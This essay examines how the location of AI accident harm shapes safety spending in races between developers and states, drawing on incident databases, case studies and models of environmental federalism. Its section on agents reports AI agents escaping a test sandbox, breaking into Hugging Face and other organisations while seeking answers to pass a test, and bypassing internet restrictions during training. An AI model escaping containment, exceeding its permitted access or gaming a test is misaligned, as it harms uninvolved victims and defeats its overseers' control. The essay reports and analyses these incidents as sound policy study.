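# How the Geographic Reach of AI Accident Costs Affects Safety in Races Between Developers and States

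## What counts as an accident, a race and a local cost

Companies and governments are racing to build and use more capable artificial intelligence, and each decides how much effort to put into keeping its systems from doing harm. When a system fails anyway, the harm may stay in the country where the system was used, fall on another country, or affect all the competitors at once. Economics, game theory and international law all bear on whether where the harm falls changes how careful the competitors are, but the three fields use some of the same words for different things.

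### Accidents, misuse and structural harm

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes without its developer or deployer intending it. The deployer is the party that puts the system into use and chooses how safe it is. It can be the company that built the system or a state.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, distinguish accidents from misuse and structural harm. Their example of an accident is a self-driving car that collides with something because its software misread the scene. In misuse, a person uses the system to cause harm, for example by making a fake video to disrupt an election. In structural harm, the system works as designed and nobody abuses it, but its existence changes people's incentives. Their main example is that if AI made it much easier to track submarines and missile launchers, a state might fear losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike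 and escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

Harm is misuse, not an accident, if anyone intended it. Phishing with a chatbot is therefore misuse, because the criminal intends the harm even though the chatbot's developer does not.

Accidents are harder to separate from structural harm, because competition can make an accident likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that before Uber's fatal self-driving crash in 2018, engineers had switched off the emergency braking system because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad next to its competitors. Nobody intended the death, so it was an accident, though somebody did choose the risk. Some people would rather not call such cases accidents. One reader of the LessWrong post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* took its argument to be that negligent harm falls between accident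 and misuse. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. Shah's usage suits the study of races better, because the accidents of most interest are those that somebody could have paid to prevent.

### Races and what safety costs in them

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, define a technological race as a contest between developers in which coming first is worth the most, second less, and third less still. A race need not have a finishing line, because companies may compete to stay ahead for as long as the technology keeps improving. It depends on an advantage to being early, which Askell and her co-authors concede may be weak or absent, because a latecomer can borrow from the front-runner's research and knows more about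 the market. Where latecomers do well, developers gain less from speed, which eases the pressure on safety.

States can race too, for military or political advantage. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that gain technical knowledge over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The more capable version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster that hurts both sides.

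How tempting the gamble looks depends on the stakes, which are the value of winning plus the loss a racer suffers if its rival wins. That loss grows with enmity, which is how bad a racer thinks a rival's victory would be. If the United States were developing a new weapon, Britain would be unlikely to sacrifice safety to catch up, but Russia might. In the model, enmity either raises the risk of disaster or has no effect on it.

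The choice between versions is a case of the safety-performance trade-off, which *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes as dividing resources between performance, which raises the chance of winning, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. *To regulate or not* (2019) has perhaps the simplest formal version, in which a safe racer pays a cost c > 0 and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe racer pays nothing and moves at a speed s > 1. In the experimental race game of *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe choice moves a company forward by 1.0 per round and an unsafe one by 1.5. Over nine rounds, the average length of a race, a company that always chooses safety advances 9 units and one that never does advances 13.5.

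For companies at the frontier, much of the trade-off between safety and winning is over how to use computing power. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, research on capability and research on safety, so any increase in one share reduces the others. In the baseline scenario, a lab at full speed gives half of its computing power to capability research and 5 percent to safety. Both figures are assumptions, not measurements of any lab. Safety spending here means the money, computing power and time that a racer gives to preventing accidents instead of to winning.

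That definition leaves out much of what engineers would call safety work. A system that fails less often is a better product, so a racer will invest in that kind of reliability even if it has no concern for accidents. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, list reliability improvements among the work that is hard to separate from capability gains. They consider shutdown mechanisms, access controls and incident response plans easier to separate. In a race, "safety" means the remaining work that does not itself help to win. This work may still add some speed. As Askell and colleagues note, the argument requires only that it add less speed than the same resources would add elsewhere.

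### Four circles of harm

An accident can hurt the developer, its customers, other people in the same jurisdiction, and people abroad. The further down this list the victims are, the fewer ways the developer can end up bearing the cost of the harm.

| Who suffers the harm | What brings the cost back to the firm | Does the deploying state suffer it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The firm bears it directly | Yes, if the firm operates there |
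| Its customers | Lost sales, damaged reputation, lawsuits | Yes, for customers who live there |
| Others in the same jurisdiction | Mainly liability law and regulation | Yes |
| People abroad | Foreign courts or lost markets, if anything | No |

Askell and colleagues use a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault to show that a faulty product can endanger bystanders as well as customers. A brake failure would have put pedestrians and other drivers at risk, along with the vehicle's occupants. Buyers who learn of such a fault can pay less or go elsewhere, but pedestrians can't apply this pressure because they aren't customers. Economists call the harm to pedestrians a negative externality, a cost that falls on somebody outside the transaction. Pressure from customers can even increase the danger to bystanders. *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) gives the example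 of driving software that puts so much weight on the safety of passengers, who pay for the car, that it raises the risk to pedestrians.

The same pedestrian's injury is an external cost for the firm but a local cost for the state, because he lives there, its hospitals treat him, and his family may vote. Whether a cost is local therefore depends on who is choosing the level of safety. That party's own cost is the part of the harm it suffers or pays for. A firm's own cost may be a small fraction of what its city loses. A government's will usually be larger, at least if it counts its residents' losses as its own.

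Factors other than distance can also keep a firm's own cost low. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that private actors have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source, all of which can happen within a single country. A company also cannot pay out more than it has, so Askell and colleagues expect companies to give too little weight to the very largest accidents.

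Laboratory races tend to leave all of this out. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, an unlucky company loses its whole payoff from the race, including any prize, and this private risk is the only cost of unsafe work. Another experiment, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), lists its focus on private risk among its limitations, since many real failures hurt other people. Games like these can show how racers respond to their own costs, but not how they respond to costs that fall on others.

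### Home states and deploying jurisdictions

Suppose a developer builds a model in one country and customers use it in a hundred. The home state is the country that hosts the developer and can regulate it. Each of the hundred countries is a deploying jurisdiction, meaning a state where somebody puts the model into use. Accident harm is a local cost if it falls inside the deploying jurisdiction and a foreign cost if it falls outside.

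Now suppose that the hundred countries, including the home state, use the model equally and that the effects of every accident stay in the country where it happens. All of the costs are then local, but 99% of them fall outside the home state, whose government has the most direct control over the developer. Real use is surely less even, but Blomquist and colleagues describe a similar imbalance, in which a few countries develop frontier AI, many more mainly use what others have built, and a failure can affect all of them.

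International law defines cross-border harm in terms similar, but not identical, to those used here. The *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of lawyers, define transboundary harm as harm that one country, the "State of origin", causes on another country's territory or anywhere else that the other country controls or has jurisdiction over. The two countries need not share a border. The State of origin is the one where the hazardous activities "are planned or are carried out". A chemical plant is normally planned and operated in the same country, but an AI model may well be planned in one country and operated in another, and on a plain reading both the home state and the deploying jurisdiction could then qualify.

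### Harm abroad and harm to everyone

A common cost is accident harm that strikes every racer, whoever caused it. Common and foreign costs both cross borders, but they affect a racer's reasoning differently. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, contrasts the textbook externality, which a third party bears entirely, with a risk that falls on all the players alike. Gan models the second kind, in which a catastrophe that starts at any one lab destroys what every lab stood to gain, while each lab considers only its share of the danger it adds.

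Simple arithmetic shows the difference. Let p be the chance that a state's own system causes an accident, q the chance that its rival's system does, and h the harm to the state if an accident reaches it.

- If every accident stays where it starts, the state's expected loss is p × h. Enough safety spending would bring that close to zero.
- If the state's accidents all land in some third country, its expected loss from them is zero whatever p is, unless somebody makes it pay. Safety spending saves it nothing.
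- If the cost is common, the loss arrives when either system fails. Treating the two failures as independent, the expected loss is (p + q − pq) × h.

With p and q both at 10 percent and h at 100, the local loss is 10 and the common loss is 19. A state that made its own system perfectly safe would cut its local loss to zero but still face a common loss of 10 because of its rival. Its caution would reduce the common loss by 9, nearly as much as the 10 it would take off the local loss. In this simple calculation, a common cost therefore gives a racer some reason for care. But the racer cannot escape the danger alone, and if slowing down lets a less careful rival win, q may rise. The calculation also leaves out the prize and the rival's response, which determine how much of the reason for care remains.

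### Three cases

If a robotaxi hits a cyclist in the city where it operates, the harm is local. Because the cyclist is a bystander, the firm's own cost depends on courts, regulators and whether passengers stop riding after hearing the news. If the firm is based in another country, its home state may suffer no harm.

In another case, an AI agent (a system that carries out long tasks on its own, with access to software tools) working for a company in one country wrongly deletes data on the servers of a firm in another. This is a foreign cost. If the injured firm is a customer, it can at least complain under its contract and stop paying; if it is a stranger, it has to find a court with jurisdiction over someone it can sue. The definition is slightly harder to apply when the foreign firm rents its servers inside the deploying jurisdiction, because the damage happens in one country and the loss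 falls on owners in another. For analyzing incentives, it makes sense to classify the cost by where the loss falls, even though the Commission's test is based on territory.

The last case is an AI system that escapes all human control. This is an accident if nobody wanted it, and it harms all four circles: the developer, its customers, its neighbours and everyone abroad, including rivals. Although the deploying jurisdiction suffers great harm, the cost is common rather than local, because the same ruin would have come from a rival's system. A smaller escape, which engineers could contain within one company's network, would be a local or a foreign cost like any other.

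Where the harm from an accident falls may affect how much a developer or state that wants to win spends on safety. The simplest reason to think so is that a racer may hesitate to risk losses it would bear itself.

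## Where the costs of AI accidents have fallen so far

Whether racers bear the losses from their own accidents depends a good deal on what kind of system fails. A self-driving car can only damage what is near it, but a chatbot can harm people in any country where they can use it, and an agent with internet access can reach badly secured servers anywhere. The main public databases do not list what an accident cost or who paid for it, so the evidence comes partly from counts of news reports and partly from a few incidents that the companies involved have described.

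### What the incident databases show

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, runs one of the two best-known databases, the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In early October 2026, it listed about 18,100 events, counting both incidents, in which an AI system led to harm, and hazards, in which one plausibly could have. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service supplies the articles, and a language model uses the top three on each event to fill in details such as the country where it occurred.

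Of the monitor's 17 newest entries on 6 October, all dated 3 or 4 October, six were tagged United States, four South Korea and two India. Germany, Japan, North Korea, Turkey and Vietnam had one each. The sample is far too small to rank countries. Few of the entries are accidents. Those about fake nude videos, extortion and bank hacking describe misuse, and one entry, listed as a hazard, is about a speech in which the head of SoftBank warned about AI. The clearest accident is a Tesla robotaxi hitting a dog in Austin, Texas. Three of the four South Korean entries concern the same wave of attacks on lenders. The attack on Hyundai Capital came through foreign internet addresses, but its entry is tagged South Korea, so a tag can give the victim's country without showing where the system operated.

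The latest shares by country come from *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025), which examined the 905 incidents held in May 2024 by AIAAIC, another open database. The United States accounted for 46.9 percent of them, Britain for 6.5 percent and China for 5.9 percent. A further 5.2 percent were labeled "Global" or "USA; Global". The country field can refer to where an incident originated, where it mainly had its effects, or both, so an American system that harmed people in Kenya might appear under either country.

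The AI Incident Database, the other well-known collection, had no country field, though it does list the people harmed. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) sorted the database's cases by location and found the most in the United States, China and Britain. It linked this to how far AI had developed in those countries.

All of these figures depend on who reports incidents. Seven submitter names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70 percent of the AI Incident Database in 2024. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that the database's reports come almost exclusively from English-language media, and the media prefer surprising or controversial stories. According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), an incident enters the database only if somebody notices the harm, recognises that AI caused it, records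 it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. A shocking chatbot answer in the United States easily meets these conditions, but a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a non-English-speaking country may never appear, even if it harms many more people.

This bias probably makes the databases show the harm from American systems as more domestic than it is. The developers with the most coverage are mostly American, and English-language reporters are more likely to hear about a victim in Texas than one in Thanh Hóa, Vietnam.

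Counting incidents is also a poor way to measure harm. AI News, citing Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reported 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database for all of 2025 and 435 in the OECD monitor for January 2026 alone. The OECD's monthly figure is about 14 times as high, and much of that gap must come from its broader, automated method. A single entry can also represent thousands of cases. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm by an American user or failed to discourage it. They found 12 matching entries for 2025, which together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

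Mandatory reporting won't fill the gap soon. The European Union requires reports of serious incidents but does not require anyone to publish them. California's law covers only the most serious incidents at a few frontier developers, and it does not require publication either. Mengesha and colleagues found no other AI reporting rules in force anywhere as of May 2026, although New York's take effect in 2027.

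Even less is known about what incidents cost the companies responsible. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compared 1,901 incidents with the risks that companies disclosed to American investors. It could not establish whether an incident missing from the filings had cost the company nothing or had a cost the company did not disclose. The sample also excludes companies that do not make these filings, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet, Google's parent.

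### Machines in physical space

A self-driving car, a delivery robot or a factory arm can injure only people near it, so the jurisdiction where it is deployed bears nearly all of the harm, as with the robotaxi and driver-assistance crashes in the United States. The harm crosses a border only if the machine does, as a ship or a drone can, or if the accident spreads, as a chemical leak from an automated plant might.

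A single software fault can cause accidents in many countries. If a carmaker sends the same faulty update to vehicles in 20 countries, people may crash in all 20, and the local costs of those crashes would fall mostly outside the carmaker's home state.

Weapons are the main exception, because militaries build them to reach other countries. On 3 October 2026, the OECD monitor listed a North Korean test of a medium-range missile that uses AI to change course and evade interception. If its software failed, such a missile could land in a country that had no part in the dispute.

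Public records would be a poor guide to how often military systems fail in this way. Governments have security reasons to keep such failures secret, and civilian researchers often exclude military systems. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tested its criteria on ten incidents and discarded the one about AI systems that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify targets, because military use was outside its scope.

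### Services sold to users abroad

People use online AI services from other countries, so accidents can happen outside the developer's home state. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a user abroad, that user or somebody nearby suffers. Mengesha and colleagues put the users of general-purpose AI in the billions. Since the United States has about 340 million people, more than four in five of those users must live elsewhere. Some of them are in China and use Chinese services, so they are in the developer's home state. But most users of American services are probably abroad.

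*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* cites one of the few figures on the possible scale of harm, OpenAI's disclosure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure does not show that ChatGPT caused their condition. But if its answers make even a small share of them worse, the burden falls on families and health services wherever those users live.

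Much smaller harms can cross borders too. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes an Australian regional mayor whom ChatGPT falsely implicated in a foreign bribery scandal. He considered suing OpenAI for defamation, but the claim did not go ahead. To the extent that Australians read the falsehood in Australia, the harm was local to the jurisdiction where ChatGPT was deployed and entirely outside OpenAI's home state. American victims have sometimes got further with their claims. Mengesha and colleagues cite a CNN report from January 2026 that Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, and Google had agreed to settle lawsuits over mental health harms and suicides among teenagers. These cases are only loosely comparable to the mayor's, because a wrongful death is much graver than a false statement about a politician.

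Governments can block an online service at the border, unlike a polluted river. After an update to the chatbot Grok let users make sexualised images of real women and children, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation, TIME reported. That was misuse, but a government could also block a service over an accident. Blocking stops further harm but doesn't compensate anyone already harmed.

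### Agents acting on networks

An AI agent on a network can hurt people who have never used it and don't know it exists. Its developer's controls and the victim's own security may limit the harm it does, but national borders do very little to limit where that harm occurs.

In the best-documented case, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models, running as agents, got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers and has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind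 it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and access to the company's internal messaging. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* adds that the only customer content they accessed, by Hugging Face's account, was five datasets that appeared to be connected to the test and a similar one. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, told an audience in Helsinki in November that nobody had stolen critical data.

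Much of Hugging Face's loss was therefore probably staff time spent on the response. Staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Wolf said that safety restrictions stopped commercial models from processing the evidence, so his team had to switch to an open model. The company also went to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. These accounts give numbers of servers and events, but no dollar figure.

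Other outsiders suffered smaller intrusions. Before reaching Hugging Face, an agent took over an application run by a customer of Modal, a cloud company based in New York. Modal's chief technology officer said that the customer had left the application open to anyone and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (quoted in Willison, 2026).

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over what his office calls at least 80 cyber incidents. IBTimes UK reports that the complaint also cites incidents involving RubyGems, which distributes open-source software, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, and Australian government websites. No court has tested these allegations. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but had made only 27 public. If so, the public has no description of about two-thirds of the incidents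 and does not know which countries their victims were in.

Most of the victims that the companies or the complaint name are American, and the websites in Australia are the clear exception. This pattern in 2026 may reflect where the internet's infrastructure is, more than any tendency of agents to cause accidents in their own country. The agents seem to have chosen targets for what was on them, regardless of country, and many of the companies that host the world's code, data and models are American, as OpenAI is. An agent that escaped from a laboratory in Seoul or London and looked for the same answers would also have ended up at Hugging Face, and most of the cost would then have been foreign.

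Anthropic, another American developer, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). Software that one model released ran on 15 systems. As at Hugging Face, the victims had not agreed to take part in any test.

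An OECD monitor entry from 4 October 2026 covers Google's programme of rewards for people who find flaws in open-source software. Google temporarily suspended the programme because it received so many AI-generated reports, often false or trivial. If the senders just hoped for a reward and did not check what their software had written, the damage was an accident that built up gradually from thousands of careless acts. The entry is tagged United States, but anybody with an internet connection could have sent the reports, and the users of the open-source software, who also lose if real flaws take longer to fix, live all over the world.

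### What the developers themselves lost

OpenAI's agents also harmed OpenAI itself. Their activity knocked out an internal software service on 4 July, and OpenAI had to rebuild it. By 19 July, the agents had full administrator access to one of the company's research clusters. OpenAI says that the events did not affect its customers' data or how its products worked, so it probably lost little revenue directly. The damage might have been smaller if the company had acted sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs or failed to act on them, and OpenAI says that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' activity in late May.

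The larger loss was time. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its frontier training runs. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company paused training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

A second pause followed in September. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its restrictions and used an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before anyone stepped in. OpenAI then said it would pause all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models, as Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press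 instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had dropped the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after the model did not reliably stay within its limits in internal tests.

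Anthropic halted its external cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The companies chose to pause for all these weeks, so the pauses are better counted as safety spending in response to the accidents than as costs of the accidents themselves. The direct costs to OpenAI were an outage, a compromised cluster, an investigation and a lawsuit. A developer with the same losses and less concern for safety might have kept training.

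It is also unclear how much of the response was due to the July incident. OpenAI attributes its stronger safeguards partly to that incident and partly to the abilities of its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra. It began releasing the model on 3 September, six days after resuming its largest run, so the summer's pauses did not delay the release for long. Shelving a release in October looks like a bigger sacrifice, but that decision followed internal tests and may have had little to do with harm to anyone outside the company.

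The lawsuit could still shift more of the cost to OpenAI. California is seeking $2,500 from each of the two defendants for every violation it proves. If the court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. But the court could count violations differently, and the state is also seeking an injunction and an order to remove the alleged danger. An order that limited how OpenAI tests or trains its models could cost it far more than the fines.

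### A comparison from ordinary software

None of these incidents has a public estimate of total losses. A 2024 failure of ordinary software does, and it gives some idea of how small a share of the losses can fall on the company that caused them.

On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that made their computers crash. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows machines. This was less than 1 percent of the total, but the effects were widespread because airlines, banks and hospitals relied on those machines. Airlines cancelled flights in the United States and elsewhere, and family doctors in England lost access to patient records.

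Parametrix, a company that models cyber risks for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of that. The worldwide loss was higher, since the estimate leaves out smaller companies and everyone abroad, but it shows that a substantial part of the harm fell in CrowdStrike's home country.

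CrowdStrike bore very little of the loss. It reported about $55 million in costs from the incident for the two quarters from August 2024 to January 2025, and expected to give up about $60 million in revenue over the same period through concessions to customers. Together these come to about 2 percent of Parametrix's figure. Delta Air Lines, which put its losses at about $500 million, sued, while CrowdStrike's lawyers maintained that the contract capped CrowdStrike's liability in the single-digit millions. CrowdStrike's shares lost about a third of their value within weeks but had recovered by early 2025.

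The comparison has limits. CrowdStrike's customers had signed its contracts, whereas Hugging Face had agreed to nothing and might have a stronger claim against OpenAI. A security update also reaches millions of machines at once, which none of the agents in 2026 did. But an AI model that many companies depend on could fail in the same way, and the CrowdStrike case suggests that the company responsible can have a small own cost even when the local cost is enormous. CrowdStrike's failure did not impose a common cost either, because its rivals could keep selling working products.

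### Pathogens and loss of control

The two most feared kinds of accident are still hypothetical, so any view about where their costs would fall depends on assumptions about how they would spread.

An engineered pathogen could escape, for example from a laboratory where an AI system helps design organisms for research. If it were contagious, infected travellers would carry it abroad. Covid-19 reached nearly every country within months, although many governments closed their borders. States would probably share the cost of such an escape, because the state where it happened could neither keep the disease in nor be sure of protecting its own people. The cost might still be very unequal, because a rich state with a vaccine industry would suffer less than a poor one. A pathogen that spreads poorly between people might never leave the region where it escaped.

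In the other case, people lose control of an AI system for good. Such a system could copy itself to servers in many countries, so the developer's government could not stop it by switching off machines in its own territory. The July incident involved a small and temporary loss of control. At Hugging Face, the agents collected credentials from machines in four cloud regions (groups of data centres), which may be on different continents, but the companies contained the intrusion. A larger escape would impose a common cost if it could not be contained, and nobody knows how likely that is.

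### A judgement for each type

| Type of system | Where the costs fall | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Machines in physical space | Mainly local | Records of military failures are thin |
| Services sold to users abroad | Mainly local to the place of use, but for American services largely outside the home state | Databases miss much of the harm outside English-speaking countries |
| Agents acting on networks | Unknown in general; for American developers, mainly local so far | Few cases, and many undisclosed |
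| Engineered pathogens | No cases; probably common | A poorly spreading pathogen could stay local |
| Loss of control | No large-scale cases; common if nobody can contain it | Smaller escapes would be local or foreign |

The judgement about machines is the firmest because it depends more on physics than on incident counts. The judgement about agents could easily shift towards mainly foreign costs if the undisclosed incidents turned out to have mostly foreign victims, or if developers outside the United States began to have accidents like OpenAI's.

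## The argument that local costs restrain racers

When the harm from an accident stays where the system is deployed, as it mostly does with cars and other machines, the deployer has a selfish reason to be careful. Caution protects the deployer even if it has no treaty with its rivals and does not trust them. Advocates of this argument expect self-interest to restrain even a racer that badly wants to win.

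### Four premises

The argument needs four things to be true:

1. The harm lands at home, inside the deploying jurisdiction.
2. Whoever sets the level of safety feels the harm, whether through injuries, lost sales, lawsuits or lost votes.
3. They foresee it before they choose.
4. It outweighs what they would gain from going faster.

If all four conditions hold, a racer keeps up its safety spending even when its rival stops. The rival's recklessness then hurts only the rival, apart from any effect on who wins.

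Each premise may be only partly true, and the shortfalls can combine to remove the restraint. Suppose that cutting safety adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would do 1,000 of harm. The expected harm is 100, and the time saved is worth 30 to the racer. If 80 percent of the harm lands at home and the racer's decision-maker feels half of that, the decision-maker counts an expected harm of 40. That is more than 30, so it keeps spending on safety. But if it also believes that the added risk is only 5 points, it counts just 20 and cuts safety. The three shortfalls multiply, so the decision-maker counts only a fifth of the expected harm.

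The gain from speed depends on the stakes and on how much a little more speed improves the chance of winning, and has little to do with where accidents happen. The same local cost might therefore restrain two companies competing for a city's taxi business but not two states competing for military supremacy.

### Why unsafe technology puts off its own users

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that an unsafe technology usually makes the world worse only if it endangers mainly people who don't use it. If flying were so dangerous that the risk outweighed the benefit, people would stay on the ground. If the benefit is larger, they fly and are better off on average, even though a few of them die. Planes don't make the world worse in either case. Unlike a bridge that might collapse, which mostly endangers the people crossing it, a virus that can escape from a laboratory mainly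 endangers people who don't use it.

He also expects the danger to outsiders to shrink with time, because the less safe a technology is, the less anyone wants to use it, and everybody involved has some reason to fix it. The exception is a failure so bad that nobody can fix anything afterwards.

Garfinkel accepts that people sometimes adopt a technology that does great harm overall, but he thinks that several conditions have to hold together:

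- Each unit of the technology gives its user a large benefit.
- The risk to the user is small.
- The risk to everyone else is large.
- Safety improves slowly.

Weapons of mass destruction come unusually close to meeting these conditions. A state that fears invasion will accept a lot of risk for a deterrent, the weapons are meant to harm other people, and keeping them ready for use makes mistaken use harder to prevent. Garfinkel therefore finds it easier to see how accidents could do permanent damage if AI systems resemble superweapons than if AI spreads gradually through ordinary business. When a reader objected that competition can overcome users' reluctance, as it did when the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers in the air, Garfinkel agreed that it could in the right circumstances.

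Garfinkel distinguishes users from non-users, not people at home from people abroad. His argument applies to states only if a government counts harm to local bystanders as its own loss. The whole state is then in the position of his airline passenger.

A commenter made a similar claim about companies in 2020, under a post by Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who studies AI governance. Dafoe had written that intense competition leads decision-makers to cut corners on safety. The commenter answered that buyers of cars and baby products often pay extra for safety, so companies advertise it. The commenter thought competition lowers safety too far only when the harm falls on third parties, and wrote that if advanced AI threatened only its developers and their customers, "AI safety would not be a big problem."

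Another reader pointed out that carmakers had taken decades to fit seat belts as standard. The commenter replied that buyers hadn't wanted them, and that only 2 percent of Ford's customers paid for belts when the company offered them for $27. This is a fair defence of Ford, but it weakens the general argument, because people whose own lives were at risk turned down a cheap precaution. They did so either because they disliked wearing a belt or because they underestimated the chance of a crash. If they underestimated it, the fact that they would bear the harm themselves didn't restrain them, because they didn't foresee it.

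### Competing jurisdictions with local pollution

Economists have studied a similar question about pollution. Suppose towns or states compete for factories, which cost less to run where pollution rules are lax. Each government might relax its rules to attract business until all of them allow more pollution than their residents want. This "race to the bottom" could happen even if no pollution crossed from one town or state into another.

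In *Economic Competition Among Jurisdictions*, the economists Oates and Schwab (1988) showed that, under certain assumptions, jurisdictions competing for investment do not set environmental standards too low when pollution stays local. Oates (2001), in *A Reconsideration of Environmental Federalism*, distinguished purely local pollution from pollution that spills over to neighbours and from pollution, such as greenhouse gases, that has the same effect wherever it is emitted. These three types correspond roughly to the local, foreign and common costs of AI accidents.

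The main assumptions are:

- There are many jurisdictions, each too small to affect the return that investors can earn elsewhere, and none of them tries to outmanoeuvre its neighbours.
- All pollution stays in the jurisdiction that produces it.
- The residents of a jurisdiction are alike, work where they live, and get the policy that the majority wants.
- The government can set both a pollution standard and a tax or subsidy on capital, meaning the factories and machines that investors could put somewhere else.

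*Petchey's (2015) Extension of Oates & Schwab's (1988) Efficiency Result Revisited* (Eichner and Pethig, 2017) gives a compact version of the argument. Capital k and emissions g produce output F(k, g). Outside investors require a return of r on each unit of capital, so the residents' income is F(k, g) − rk. Each unit of emissions does the residents harm worth δ.

1. One more unit of capital adds an amount F_k to output and costs r. The residents gain from attracting capital until F_k = r.
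2. If the government taxes capital at a rate t, firms stop investing when F_k = r + t, which is too early. If it subsidises capital, it attracts investment that is worth less than it costs. The best tax is therefore zero.
3. One more unit of emissions adds F_g to output and does δ of harm. A laxer standard also draws in capital, which is why people fear a race to the bottom. But when the tax is zero, the last unit of capital adds exactly what it costs, so the residents gain nothing by attracting slightly more. They allow emissions only until F_g = δ.
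4. Nobody outside the jurisdiction suffers from its emissions, so δ is the whole cost to society. The standard that is best for the residents is also the efficient one.

The governments in this model compete for investors, who are free to leave. This competition does no damage because when a government weakens its standard to attract a factory, its own residents breathe all of the added pollution.

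The result is fragile, as Oates and Schwab pointed out. If the government taxes capital, each new factory brings in revenue on top of what it adds to private incomes. Suppose one more unit of pollution would add 8 to output and cause 10 of harm. A government with no tax on capital would not allow it. If the laxer rule also attracted investment that paid 3 in tax, the total gain would be 11, and the government would allow it. Standards can also be inefficient when residents' interests differ, for example when a majority depends on factory wages and a minority does not.

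The assumption that every jurisdiction is small is probably the least realistic one for AI, because only a few states host frontier developers and some of them are very large. Eichner and Pethig find that a jurisdiction big enough to influence the return on capital uses its policies to push that return down. Investment ends up too low, while emissions may be too high or too low. The small-jurisdiction model also leaves out the prize that a state loses when it loses a race. In the model, a town that loses a factory at the margin loses almost nothing, because the factory was worth only about what it cost.

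### The case against central rules

The result soon entered an American debate about whether the federal government should set environmental standards for the states. Revesz (1997), in *The Race to the Bottom and Federal Environmental Regulation*, restated his 1992 case against the view that federal rules were needed to stop states from undercutting each other.

Revesz compares states competing for industry to sellers of the right to locate in their territory, and competition between sellers is normally good for society. Oates and Schwab's model supports the analogy for pollution. Revesz concedes that states sometimes behave strategically, but he argues that this can make standards too strict as well as too lax. A company with market power may be able to get a lax standard from a state, while a state with market power may be able to impose a strict one on a company. Finally, even if states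 did set their standards too low, federal standards would not end the competition, because states would go on competing through taxes or other kinds of regulation.

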